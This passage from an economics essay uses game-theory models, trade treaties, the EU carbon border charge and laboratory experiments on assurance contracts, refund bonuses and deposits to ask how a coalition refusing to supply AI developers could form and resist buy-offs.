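| 1 | −20 | 0 | −15 |
| 2 | −20 | 0 | −30 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | −90 |
| 7 | 80 | 100 | −5 |
| 9 | 80 | 100 | −35 |

With nine others refusing, a free-rider saves 20 but loses 135 in business, so everyone stays. If nobody else is refusing, nobody excludes free-riders, and a lone refuser loses 20. The example therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone refuses and one in which nobody does. Joining is the better choice only if at least two others are refusing.

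A group of exactly seven refusers was stable before but no longer is, because each of the three outsiders would raise its payoff from −5 to 80 by joining. All ten can now refuse, even though none of them is decisive, because each spare member adds 15 to what a member would lose by leaving.

A minimum-participation clause can get the group past the tipping point. Suppose the pledge, including its promise to exclude outsiders, takes effect only when seven people have signed. Signing then can't make anyone worse off, and once seven have signed, the other three want to join. A clause at seven let three people free-ride when there was no exclusion, but with exclusion it brings in all ten. A buyer making plain offers still has to keep four people out, though conditional offers could defeat the clause. Even mild exclusion would be enough. If each of seven members made an outsider lose only 3, the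 total loss of 21 would exceed the 20 that the outsider saves.

### Would the members carry out the threat?

Excluding someone usually also hurts those who exclude him. Suppose each refuser who excludes a free-rider also loses 15. If nine people refuse and one doesn't, the refusal still succeeds, and each of the nine gets 80 by ignoring the free-rider or 65 by excluding him. They would rather ignore him, so he can expect not to be excluded.

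The threat to exclude an outsider is believable if dealing with him would harm the members more than excluding him would. Suppose the tenth person would defeat the refusal by passing on to the AI agents whatever the nine supplied. Each of the nine would then save 15 by continuing to deal with him, but lose 100. In the ozone treaty, the risk that production would move abroad gave members a similar reason to act. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives another example, the treaty that limits oil pollution from ships. Coastal states had their own incentive to bar tankers that didn't meet the treaty's standard from their ports.

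Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, simulated two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the environmental damage they suffer. An embargo on free-riders could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive, depending on the differences between the groups. In some cases, a believable threat of an embargo would have held a worldwide agreement together, but the members would not have carried it out. Payments among the members could sometimes make the threat believable.

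Members' own losses also matter when they carry out the threat. In the model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), sanctions enlarge the stable coalition, but they help less when members bear half of the losses they impose. Used separately, sanctions support a slightly larger coalition than benefits reserved for members, but the benefits produce a much higher total payoff. Using both gives the largest coalition and the lowest emissions. A refusal coalition could similarly offer its members something outsiders don't get, such as access to one another's data.

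### A tariff on everyone outside

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. This penalty would benefit the members that impose it, because a large importer can gain from a small tariff when foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. Most sanctions lack this advantage. When Europe restricts Russian energy companies, for instance, European consumers are likely to pay more for energy.

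Nordhaus estimated how large a tariff the club would need by dividing the world into 15 regions and combining four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%. A program repeatedly picked a group of regions at random and switched them in or out of the club if all of them would gain. It stopped when it could find no such group, or when the membership began to cycle.

| Minimum carbon price, per ton | Result |
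|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Every region joins at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains at a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | Even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $100, most regions chose to pay the tariff rather than join, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm from a given tariff does not. With so few members collecting the tariff, it did little harm to those outside. At medium tariff rates, the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. A coalition that asks for a larger sacrifice needs a heavier penalty, and without one it may achieve less than if it had asked for less.

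Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would gain by joining at a carbon price of $25, assuming that all other high-income countries have joined. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year worse off joining than staying out. A 4% tariff on non-members would make it $44.1 billion better off joining, because it would avoid a loss of $15.6 billion from other members' tariffs and gain $36.7 billion from tariffs on the countries still outside.

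The larger of those two sums is unreliable because it shrinks as more countries join, leaving fewer outsiders to charge, and depends on the outsiders not retaliating. Avoiding other members' tariffs would still be reason enough to join, because $15.6 billion exceeds $8.2 billion.

### If the outsiders hit back

Nordhaus's proposal would change trade law to let the club charge its tariff and to forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg consider the ban on retaliation unrealistic. They argue that a country holds back from imposing tariffs only because it expects others to hold back too, so it no longer has a reason to do so once the club has imposed a tariff on it.

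Their own model allows outsiders to retaliate. Joining then pays only if the number of other members exceeds

(*N* − 1)/2 + *g*/(2*v*)

where *N* is the number of countries, *g* is what a country gains by free-riding, and *v* is the value of free trade with one partner compared with a trade war. The second term is always positive, so joining never pays unless more than half of the other countries join. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will stay out. If free-riding is worth more than free trade with everybody, nobody joins at all.

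Retaliation has a similar effect in the ten-person example. If each excluded person retaliates and lowers every refuser's payoff by 15, a person gains by joining only when at least six others are refusing, instead of two. Everyone refusing is still a stable outcome, but it is harder to reach.

Barrett and Dannenberg then ran an experiment to see whether people would reach the good outcome. It involved 600 students at two German universities, in groups of five that stayed together for 25 rounds. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute to a public good or a black card to keep out. The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. In the version where trade was worth most, the players' payoffs were:

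| | Trade not linked | Trade linked |
|---|---|---|
| All five contribute | 22 each | 22 each |
| One person free-rides | That person gets 25 | That person gets 13 |
| Nobody contributes | 17 each | 17 each |
| One person contributes alone | That person gets 14 | That person gets 2 |

Linking removes the gain from free-riding but makes contributing alone much worse. After five unlinked rounds, the groups voted on whether to link, and voted again every five rounds. In some groups, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In others, linking required three of the five players to agree, or four when trade was worth less, and those who voted for it then had to contribute for the next five rounds.

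| | Trade worth more, one vote enough | Trade worth more, agreement needed | Trade worth less, one vote enough | Trade worth less, agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that linked after the first vote | 80% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Contributions in those groups | 85% | 98% | 58% | 100% |
| Groups that linked after the last vote | 80% | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| Contributions in those groups | 94% | 99% | 72% | 100% |

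When a single vote was enough, groups linked sooner but often failed to contribute together afterwards. Failure was worst when trade was worth less, because a member then gained from contributing only if all four others did too. After their first vote, these groups averaged 10.8 per round, down from 11.3 before linking. At both values of trade, groups seldom recovered. After 15 of the 18 failures, the group either kept the link and failed again or abandoned it.

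Groups that needed an agreement started more slowly but rarely failed once they had one. In a third arrangement, a majority could impose the link, but its supporters remained free not to contribute. These groups did no better than those in which one vote was enough to impose it. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

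The software enforced that commitment and imposed the trade losses automatically. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to exclusion when they can count on it, but it does not test whether they would exclude others at their own expense.

### Europe's charge on imported carbon

The European Union has had something close to a climate club since January 2026, when its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism entered its definitive phase. As *How to navigate the EU's CBAM trilemma* (Corvino, 2026) explains, companies that import cement, iron, steel, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity or hydrogen must pay for the emissions from producing them. They pay the difference between the EU's carbon price and any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. An exporting country that introduces its own carbon price therefore collects money that would otherwise go to the EU.

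The charge on imports is milder than exclusion because anyone who pays it can keep selling. It is also being phased in between 2026 and 2034, as European heavy industry loses the free permits that have covered more than 90% of its emissions.

Nordhaus had expected border charges on carbon to do little to bring countries into a climate agreement, because they cover only the carbon in traded goods. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a border charge barely affects its coal-fired power stations.

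Early evidence is more encouraging. Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz found that the EU's trading partners sped up their plans for carbon pricing. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, found early signs that countries more exposed to the charge are more likely to adopt a carbon price, mainly among high-income and upper-middle-income countries. In a modelling study, *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) identifies Canada, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea as the most likely to follow the EU. It estimates that if they did, this would avoid 73% more emissions than if the EU acted alone.

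The Potsdam figure is a forecast. The other two findings concern what governments have done, but countries that export a lot of steel or cement to Europe may also differ from the rest in ways that make carbon pricing more likely. Importers cannot buy the certificates they need to pay the charge until February 2027, so governments that responded early did so before anyone had paid it, as they should if the threat was believable.

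It is less clear that the EU needs the charge to stop production from moving abroad, which would be the usual reason to believe such a threat. Mehling and colleagues describe the evidence for such moves as sparse, but European factories have had little reason to move so far because free permits cover most of their emissions. The EU also has a political reason to keep the charge, because voters might turn against its climate policy if foreign competitors escaped the cost.

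### Countries that cannot afford to join

Mozambique sends 74% of its exports of the covered goods to the EU, and Corvino puts this trade at about 7% of the country's GDP. The threat of exclusion should therefore make Mozambique among the first to adopt a carbon price, but the poor countries most exposed to the charge often have carbon-intensive industries and little public money to change them or set up a carbon price. Producing a unit of energy in Zimbabwe emits more than six times as much carbon dioxide as in France. Poorer countries' limited means to respond may help explain why the charge has had less effect on their policies.

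There is also an argument from fairness. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable against free-riders but not against every non-participant, since some countries have little to gain from the result. Corvino reviews four ways to reduce the harm:

- giving poor countries separate climate aid, which the EU's institutions prefer
- charging them less or exempting them
- returning the revenue to them
- letting their exporters offset the charge with approved carbon credits

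Nordhaus would exempt countries below a certain income, but an exemption removes the pressure on them to join and may attract dirty production. Returning the revenue keeps the incentive in place. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed giving three-quarters of the revenue from 2026 and 2027 to the EU's budget and the rest to a fund for Europe's own energy-intensive companies.

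A refusal coalition would face the same problem with a freelancer who needs the work or a small state that depends on one AI company for its public services. Excluding them would probably punish them more for hardship than for free-riding, and paying them to join would be kinder and perhaps more effective.

### Plastics and trade law

Governments negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution have been debating whether members should restrict trade with non-members. The EU, Norway, Ecuador, Georgia, Monaco and the Cook Islands were among those that proposed this before the second round of talks in 2023. In *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, de Anzizu (2023) argues for such a rule out of concern that, as with CFCs, factories outside the treaty would expand at the members' expense. The paper recommends that members stop trading in the banned plastics with non-members,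 and that negotiators consider banning all imports from non-members of plastics that the treaty covers. Non-members that could prove they met the treaty's standards might be exempt.

Exemptions for non-members that meet a treaty's standards need policing. The treaty on trade in endangered species (CITES) lets members trade with a non-member that issues comparable documents. Wildlife traders exploited this by routing animals and plants through non-member countries to make the trade look legal. The members responded by accepting a non-member's papers only if it had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific bodies were responsible for them. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste lets members make separate agreements with non-members if these are as strict as the convention itself, but its secretariat has no comparable check, which de Anzizu regards as a weakness.

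Trade law is a further obstacle, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members to discriminate against one another. De Anzizu argues that these rules allow restrictions on non-members if treaty members apply matching restrictions among themselves. Barrett was less confident and thought the ozone treaty's trade bans were plainly discriminatory, though by 1999 no country had complained to the WTO about them. When nearly every country has joined a treaty, few have a reason to complain.

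A climate club's tariff on all goods would be much harder to defend, since it would tax a country's exports of shoes and furniture because of emissions from its power stations. Nordhaus accepts this and wants to amend the law openly instead of relying on a broad reading of an existing exception. But countries that expect to pay the tariff would have to agree to the amendment. Nordhaus also warns that today's open trading system took decades to negotiate, and that a club should put it at risk only for a clear benefit to the climate.

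### When outsiders can go elsewhere

Exclusion works only if outsiders cannot get elsewhere what the members withhold from them. In the ten-person example, a lone free-rider loses 135 in business and saves 20, so he is better off free-riding if he can replace more than about 85% of that business. The threshold is high because each member's business is worth 15 to him. If it were worth only 3, he would need to replace about a quarter.

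Outsiders can also trade among themselves. If the largest plastics producers and their main customers all stayed out of a plastics treaty, a ban on trade with members would cost them little. Canada joined in 88% of Nordhaus's simulations with a tariff, and South Africa in only 45%. Regions were more likely to join if they traded a lot and could cut emissions cheaply, and South Africa's economy is unusually carbon-intensive.

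Companies in the chip supply chain that depend on one another's parts and equipment may be able to impose a serious loss on a defector, whereas musicians or forum users could do little more than criticise one in public.

The party being refused may also replace what a defector loses. If the other members stop sharing data with the defector or sending it customers, an AI developer can offer its own data and customers.

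## Can an assurance contract keep refusers in as well as bring them in?

Musicians or forum users who have no trade to cut off can still sign an assurance contract, promising to refuse if enough others sign by a set date. Crowdfunding sites work the same way when they collect pledges only for projects that reach their target.

For the ten people, a plain assurance contract has the same effect as the pledge with a minimum-participation clause. Someone who expects the contract to fail has nothing to lose by signing, but no reason to sign either. Economists have tried to create a reason by paying signers if too few others join.

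### Why a plain contract can still fail

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if everybody agrees to help. Everyone agreeing is an equilibrium, but so is nobody agreeing, because one person's agreement would then change nothing. If agreeing takes any effort, such as a walk to the town hall, people who expect their neighbours to stay at home should stay at home too, which makes their expectation correct.

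In the ten-person example, suppose the contract requires all ten signatures. Any list of eight or fewer signers is an equilibrium, because no single person could complete it by signing. There are 1,013 such lists, including the empty one, and only one list that succeeds.

Bagnoli and Lipman proved a more general version in 1989 for people who choose how much to give. *Assurance Contracts to Support Multi-Unit Threshold Public Goods in Environmental Markets* (Li, Liu and Swallow, 2021) restates their finding that a shortfall is an equilibrium whenever nobody values the outcome enough to make up the difference alone.

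### A bonus for signing a contract that fails

Tabarrok's solution is a refund bonus, which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signs if the contract misses its threshold. He calls this a dominant assurance contract because, under some conditions, signing becomes a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better*, an essay by Tabarrok, uses a bonus of $5 in a similar example with ten people. A bonus of 5 has these effects here:

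| Signatures required | Others who sign | A signer gets | A non-signer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0 to 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Ten | 9 | 80 | 0 |
| Seven | 0 to 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Seven | 6 | 80 | 0 |
| Seven | 7 to 9 | 80 | 100 |

If the contract requires all ten signatures, signing is always better than not signing, because a signer gets the 5 if the contract fails and the 80 if it succeeds. Everybody therefore signs, and the sponsor pays nothing. The bonus can be tiny, as long as it is worth more than the trouble of signing.

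The bonus deals with pessimism but does little about free-riding. When people can settle who signs, failure is no longer an equilibrium, because someone always gains by adding a signature to a list that is too short. But if seven signatures are enough, an eighth person still does better to free-ride, so the ten have to work out which three will stay out. If they all behave alike and cannot see one another's choices, the bonus of 5 lowers the chance of failure only from about 13% to 12%, and even a bonus of 80 leaves it at about 8%.

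Tabarrok notes an exception when only signers can enjoy the result: signing is then best whatever the threshold. A refusal would meet this condition if the AI company paid licence fees only to signers.

### When somebody pays people not to sign

The other side can pay people too. Suppose the contract requires ten signatures and carries a bonus of 5, and an AI developer offers a fixed sum to anyone who doesn't sign.

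| Developer's offer | Best choice if the other nine sign | Best choice if they don't all sign | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Sign | Sign | All ten sign |
| Between 5 and 80 | Sign | Don't sign | All ten sign, or the contract fails |
| Above 80 | Don't sign | Don't sign | The contract fails |

An offer between 5 and 80 revives the old problem, because people who expect failure would rather take the developer's money than the sponsor's bonus. The sponsor can fix this by raising the bonus above the offer. If the offer is 60, a bonus of 61 makes signing the best choice again, and the sponsor pays nothing if everyone signs.

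When the developer offers more than 80, a higher bonus makes things worse for the sponsor. If the developer offers 81 and the sponsor responds with a bonus of 100, then once nine people have signed, the tenth does better by taking the 81. The contract fails, and the other nine are glad they signed because they collect 100 each. This costs the developer 81 and the sponsor 900.

Conditional offers cost the developer less. It could promise two people 81 each for not signing if the other nine all sign, and 6 each otherwise. Both then do better by staying out, whatever anyone else does. Because neither signs, the developer owes each of them only 6, or 12 in total, while the sponsor owes 40 in total to the eight who signed. Without a bonus, the developer could have done this for almost nothing, so the bonus raises the developer's cost only a little.

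### What bonuses do in experiments

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, proposed a version in which people choose how much to pledge and the bonus is proportional to the pledge. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, tested it with participants who each made one decision per round. The participants responded to the bonus broadly as the theory predicts, but with systematic errors.

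The Cato Unbound essay says these results show that bonuses increase the supply of public goods, but Li and colleagues see no strong evidence that the bonus did better in general than a plain refund. The later experiments are more favorable to bonuses, possibly because people could watch the pledges come in.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, ran two-minute campaigns in groups of ten, with 280 students in all. Each project cost 300 and was worth between 20 and 100 to each member, who alone knew the amount. Members could see the pledges so far and add to their own, but could not withdraw them. If a campaign failed, some groups received a bonus of 20% on every pledge, and others received it only on pledges made in the first minute.

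| | No bonus | Bonus on all pledges | Bonus on early pledges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that reached 300 | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall when they failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |

Both bonuses worked better than no bonus, though the difference between the two bonuses could be chance. In campaigns without a bonus, people who saw little money arrive early became less likely to give later. When the bonus covered all pledges, many people waited until the last few seconds to pledge, and some campaigns narrowly missed the target. Campaigns that paid a bonus only for early pledges raised an average of 234 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other two versions, and people kept giving after the bonus expired. A refusal coalition could likewise pay a bonus only to its first signers, whose names would then encourage others to sign.

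A third of these campaigns still failed, although every project was worth at least 469 to its group.

Li and colleagues tested a fixed bonus in groups of five to seven people, who could fund up to six units of a good, each worth less to them than the one before. In the most successful version, anyone who had pledged at least 14 towards one of the first three units received 14 if the group failed to fund it. The share of groups that funded the first unit rose from 80% to 95%, the second from 53% to 77%, and the third from 13% to 45%. The sponsor roughly broke even on this version but lost money on the other four bonus schemes.

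Evidence from outside the laboratory is much scarcer. Liu, Li and Swallow's *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (2020) describes a 2014 appeal in Rhode Island to delay the harvest on a hayfield so that bobolinks, a grassland bird, could nest there. The researchers sent 2,000 letters, about a quarter of which never arrived. Some letters promised that if the appeal failed, donors who had given at least $40 or $60 would get $20 or $40 on top of their refund. The appeal raised $4,377 and drew 67 replies, too few to show whether the promise helped. Some recipients were puzzled that a charity would offer to pay them for a project that didn't happen.

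In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tabarrok says laboratory tests show that refund bonuses work. That seems fair for raising money when no outsider is paying people to stay out, but the experiments did not test what happens when one is.

### Large groups

Tabarrok's proof that everyone signs assumes the sponsor knows how much each person values the result. Tabarrok also considers a sponsor who knows only the range of these values. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, the sponsor earns the most by requiring signatures from about half the group, and only people who value the result at more than about $50 sign.

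Tabarrok's formula puts the sponsor's expected receipts, net of any bonuses, at $50 times the number of signatures required, times the probability that exactly that many people sign. Only an exact count makes every signer decisive, so that nobody can leave the cost to others. An exact count becomes less likely as the group grows.

| People in the group | Average total value | Chance that exactly half sign | Expected receipts |
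|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $5,000 | 8.0% | $199 |
| 400 | $20,000 | 4.0% | $399 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | 0.8% | $1,995 |

Receipts grow with the square root of the number of people, so a group a hundred times larger brings in only ten times as much. (Tabarrok's paper says they grow in proportion to the group, but its formula gives the square root.) This limit disappears if the sponsor knows that everyone values the result at more than some minimum, because it can then charge everyone slightly less than that minimum.

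A refusal is harder to finance than a dike, because its signers give up sales or services and pay the sponsor nothing. In Tabarrok's version, payments from successful contracts would cover the bonuses owed when a contract fails. In a large group, each bonus also has to be about as large as the signer's sacrifice. Suppose refusing costs each of 10,000 people $20 and the contract needs half of them to sign. It fails about half the time, usually with nearly 5,000 signatures, and each signer is then owed about $20. The sponsor would pay out around $50,000 on average.

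So a token bonus may be enough for ten chip makers whose interests are well known, but the sponsor would need a large fund for thousands of writers or forum users.

### Signing for the bonus

A bonus can also attract people who don't want the result. *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information* (An, Li and Liu, 2017) studies two people who can jointly fund something that costs 1 and is worth between 0 and 1 to each. Anyone who pledges at least a set minimum receives a bonus of that amount if the pledges fall short. If the minimum is below one-half, two minimum pledges cannot reach the target, and in one equilibrium both people pledge the minimum and collect the bonus, so the sponsor pays every time. If the minimum is exactly one-half, the chance of success is one-half, compared with two-ninths without a bonus.

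A refusal that depends on the number of signers is less exposed to this, because each signature counts whatever the signer's motive. But someone who signs hoping the contract will fail is easier to buy off if it succeeds. Suppose success would be worth only 22 to one of the ten people, instead of 100. Signing brings her 2 if the refusal goes ahead and 5 if it doesn't, so she signs and hopes it fails. In a comment on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem*, a reader warns that people in this position might try to sabotage the contract. If it succeeds anyway, a buyer can win her over for slightly more than 2, while each of the others would cost 80.

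The sponsor's risk may be useful to the signers. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows in a crowdfunding model that offering a bonus can signal a good project, since a sponsor with a weak one would have to pay more often. A union that offered its members a large bonus would similarly show confidence in their support. But a determined opponent can buy away enough signatures to make even a popular refusal miss its threshold, so the union would also have to be confident that nobody would do this.

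### After the contract takes effect

Supporters of a crowdfunded project have nothing more to do once it reaches its target and the site takes their money. A collective refusal only begins when enough parties have joined, and it may have to last for years.

The bonus does not keep refusers in, because it is payable only if too few people sign. Once enough people have signed, members can free-ride or sell out to the buyer, as they can after a treaty has met its entry threshold. Conditional offers then cost the buyer almost nothing again, so a buyer facing a generous bonus may prefer to wait until the contract has succeeded.

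Tabarrok assumes that a court can enforce the contract and compares the sponsor to a lottery that pays its prizes. A refusal coalition could partly replace the court by having the sponsor place the bonus money with an intermediary in advance. That would make the sponsor's promise believable, but it wouldn't stop a signer from quietly supplying the AI developer. The laboratory subjects couldn't break their pledges in this way because the software collected them.

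The sponsor could extend the bonus by promising to pay anyone still refusing if the refusal later collapses. A member who expects a collapse would lose 20 by staying and gain whatever the buyer is offering by leaving, so if the buyer offers 6, the sponsor would have to promise more than 26. This would reassure members who are afraid of being left behind, but the sponsor would remain liable for as long as the refusal lasts. A free-rider who expects the others to keep refusing would still leave.

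The sponsor could also offer a new contract every year. This might suit a group that withholds each year's new data, since members would know the others had recommitted before giving up another year's income. But it would also give a buyer another chance each year to block the agreement. Neither arrangement penalizes a member for defecting, and adding a penalty would require something like a deposit that defectors forfeit.

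### The other side can offer the same contract

An opponent can use an assurance contract to organise defectors. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas on a related problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell for a project to go ahead. Owners who hold out can earn more than those who sell, so each would like the others to sell. In some groups, owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. By the second half of the sessions, these groups made 35% more sales and reached the threshold nearly twice as often as groups without a bonus.

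The owners in that experiment wanted the project to succeed and disagreed only about who should sell. Members of a refusal coalition lose if the refusal ends, so a bonus alone wouldn't persuade them. An AI developer would have to combine the bonus with a conditional offer.

Suppose all ten people are refusing and seven refusers are enough. The developer offers a contract that takes effect only if at least four people accept. If fewer accept, everyone keeps refusing and those who accepted get a bonus of 5. If exactly four accept, they stop refusing and get 81 each. If more than four accept, they get 1 each.

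| Others who accept | Accepting brings | Declining brings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 85 | 80 |
| 3 | 81 | 80 |
| 4 to 9 | 1 | 0 |

Accepting is better in every row, so all ten accept. The developer pays them 10 in total, and they lose the 800 they were getting from the refusal.

The developer's contract also removes a reason for loyalty that plain offers leave in place. A member who accepts a plain offer of money may find that the refusal continues without her and that her former colleagues know what she did. Under the contract, nobody has to stop refusing until enough others have agreed to stop too, and the developer can keep the names secret until then. A member who would never be the first to stop refusing might therefore agree to stop along with a few others.

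## Can deposits and penalties outbid a private offer?

A conditional offer is cheap because a member who leaves along with several others loses nothing by leaving. With a forfeitable deposit, a defector loses the deposit whether or not the refusal survives, so the buyer has to compensate everyone it recruits for that loss.

### How large must the deposit be?

*Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) proposes a two-stage scheme. Everyone first decides whether to pay a deposit. If anybody declines, all the deposits go back and people do as they please. If everybody pays, only those who then do their agreed share get their deposits back.

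To stop free-riding, the deposit has to exceed what a member saves by free-riding. In the ten-person example, refusing costs 20, so a deposit of 21 is enough. Once all ten have paid it, refusing is each member's best choice whatever the others do. Paying the deposit is also safe. Everyone gets 100 if at least seven refuse, so a member who pays nets 80 if the other nine pay too, and loses nothing if they don't. Unlike an entry threshold, a deposit continues to deter free-riding after the agreement takes effect.

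The earlier working paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), adds a small fee to cover the holder's costs. A member who expects the others not to pay their deposits would lose the fee for nothing if she paid hers, so she stays out too. The holder could avoid this by charging the fee only once everybody has paid the deposit. The fee also limits the deposit's size, because a 5% fee on a deposit above 1,600 would exceed the 80 a member gains from the refusal.

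### What the buyer has to pay

Suppose each of the ten has paid a deposit of 120. Four defections would break the refusal, so the buyer recruits five people to ensure that none of them is decisive. Each saves 20 by defecting but loses the 120 deposit, so each needs slightly more than 100, and the buyer pays about 500 in total. The buyer also promises each of them another 100 if exactly three others defect, but never has to pay it.

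In general, if *m* defections break the refusal, refusing costs *c* and a defector loses *p*, the buyer's price is

(*m* + 1)(*p* − *c*)

If *p* is no larger than *c*, the price is close to zero. If penalties are large, the buyer does better to pay just enough people to break the refusal and compensate each of them for the lost benefit as well, as with the personal losses in Dal Bó's model. In the ten-person example, this is cheaper when the deposit is above 420.

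| Deposit per person | Cost with conditional offers | Cost with plain offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost nothing | 320 |
| 20 | Almost nothing | 400 |
| 50 | 150 | 520 |
| 120 | 500 | 800 |
| 420 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

These prices are based on the assumptions that members care only about money, that defectors are certain to lose their deposits, and that the buyer can see what everyone does, keeps its promises, and makes all its offers at once. A buyer that approaches members one at a time needs only four of them, for about 400, if everyone knows it could pay 800.

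The deposits therefore have to be large compared with what the buyer stands to gain. If ending the refusal is worth 10,000 to an AI developer, each member would have to deposit about 2,520 to make even the one-at-a-time approach unprofitable. The ten members would together deposit 25,200 to protect a refusal worth 800 to them. With a 5% fee on deposits, each would pay 126 to gain 80.

The group can get more protection from the same deposits by sharing forfeited money among the members who stay. If four people defect, the other six receive 80 each. A fifth defector would give up that 80 as well as the deposit, so the buyer must pay each of its five recruits about 180, and its total cost rises from 500 to 900. Dal Bó notes that members could set the transfers between them high enough to capture the buyer's whole gain. But members would also profit from falsely accusing one another.

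The rules for ending the refusal matter just as much. Loyal members need to get their deposits back once the refusal has collapsed, or they will keep refusing in vain to protect their money. But if defectors get refunds too, five people can leave together, end the refusal and recover their deposits, so the conditional offer again costs almost nothing.

### What people do with penalties

Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested deposits in the laboratory. With deposits, groups got nearly the full benefit of cooperation when an agreement required everyone to join, but deposits were far less effective and sometimes did harm when it required only some of them to join.

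*When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* supports the same conclusion with an experiment in which people could free-ride by staying out of an agreement or by joining and then breaking it. The results suggest that punishing members who break the agreement improves compliance only if people who stay out face a penalty too.

Resentment of outsiders may be part of the reason. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let groups of four decide whether to bind themselves to contribute. Each person had 20 points a round, and every point contributed earned each of the four either 0.4 or 0.65 points. People first said whether they were willing to be members, and those who were then voted on the plan. A single vote against stopped it. If it passed, members had to contribute everything, while outsiders could contribute as much or as little as they liked.

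| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 43% | 61% |
| Approval when three were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Approval when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution in groups without this option | 5.0 | 12.4 |

The difference between 14.1 and 12.4 could be chance. With the higher return, a three-member plan would have given each member about 38 points and the outsider 59. People in groups without a plan earned only about 34 each, yet nearly two-thirds of these three-member plans failed. In the main experiment, the software made members contribute. Another version instead fined members who didn't contribute, and people learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same.

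Larger groups bound themselves much less often in a follow-up with 308 students. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, report that groups of four did so in 39% of rounds, groups of eight in 15% and groups of twelve in 11%. About a fifth of the people who voted on plans covering most but not all of the group always voted against them. A larger group is more likely to contain such a person, and one is enough to block a plan. All members were willing to join for 37% of the plans in groups of four, but for only 2% in groups of twelve.

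Groups of ten can still get everyone to join under a different procedure. In *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008), groups of ten decided whether to join an agreement while watching a running count of how many had joined. When the agreement needed all ten, it formed in 46 of 52 rounds. When it needed six, it formed in 28. Because the requirement was fixed in advance, the groups didn't have to vote on whether to go ahead without the last few people, which is where Detemple and Kosfeld's groups got stuck.

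Members in this experiment could also break their word after joining. An auditor checked each member with 80% probability and fined those who had not contributed. Cheating saved 4 and the fine was 6, so cheating lost money on average. Even so, 32% of members cheated when the agreement needed six people, and 29% when it needed ten.

However, cheating led to an average loss of only 0.8, or eight US cents, with a one-in-five chance of gaining 40 cents. The result is therefore better evidence that small expected losses fail to deter cheating than that penalties in general fail. It also shows that enforcement can be expensive, because each member paid about 8 for the auditor, more than the 7 it cost to contribute.

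None of these experiments included a buyer. The nearest evidence on deposits as a promise to someone else comes from *Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007). One person decided whether to invest money with a second person, who could keep all the proceeds but would then forfeit a deposit they had put in escrow beforehand. A large enough deposit worked when people chose to make it.

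### Members who cannot afford a deposit

A member has to be able to pay the deposit and still bear the cost of refusing. Someone with 100 in savings who needs 20 to get through the refusal can deposit at most 80. If five of the ten members are in that position, the buyer can recruit them for about 300, however much the richer members have deposited.

Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing a large commitment into steps, such as single years, and returning the deposits after each step. Each step is less burdensome to perform, so a smaller deposit is enough to prevent free-riding. The method is less effective against a buyer, who can put the whole value of ending the refusal into one year's offer.

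A deposit also changes who joins. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2026) found that requiring a cash deposit reduced the number of people who took loans but substantially improved repayment. Riskier borrowers were less likely to accept the terms. A deposit might likewise deter the people most likely to take a private offer from joining a refusal. But a group that needs seven out of ten people to refuse can't spare members as easily as a lender can spare customers.

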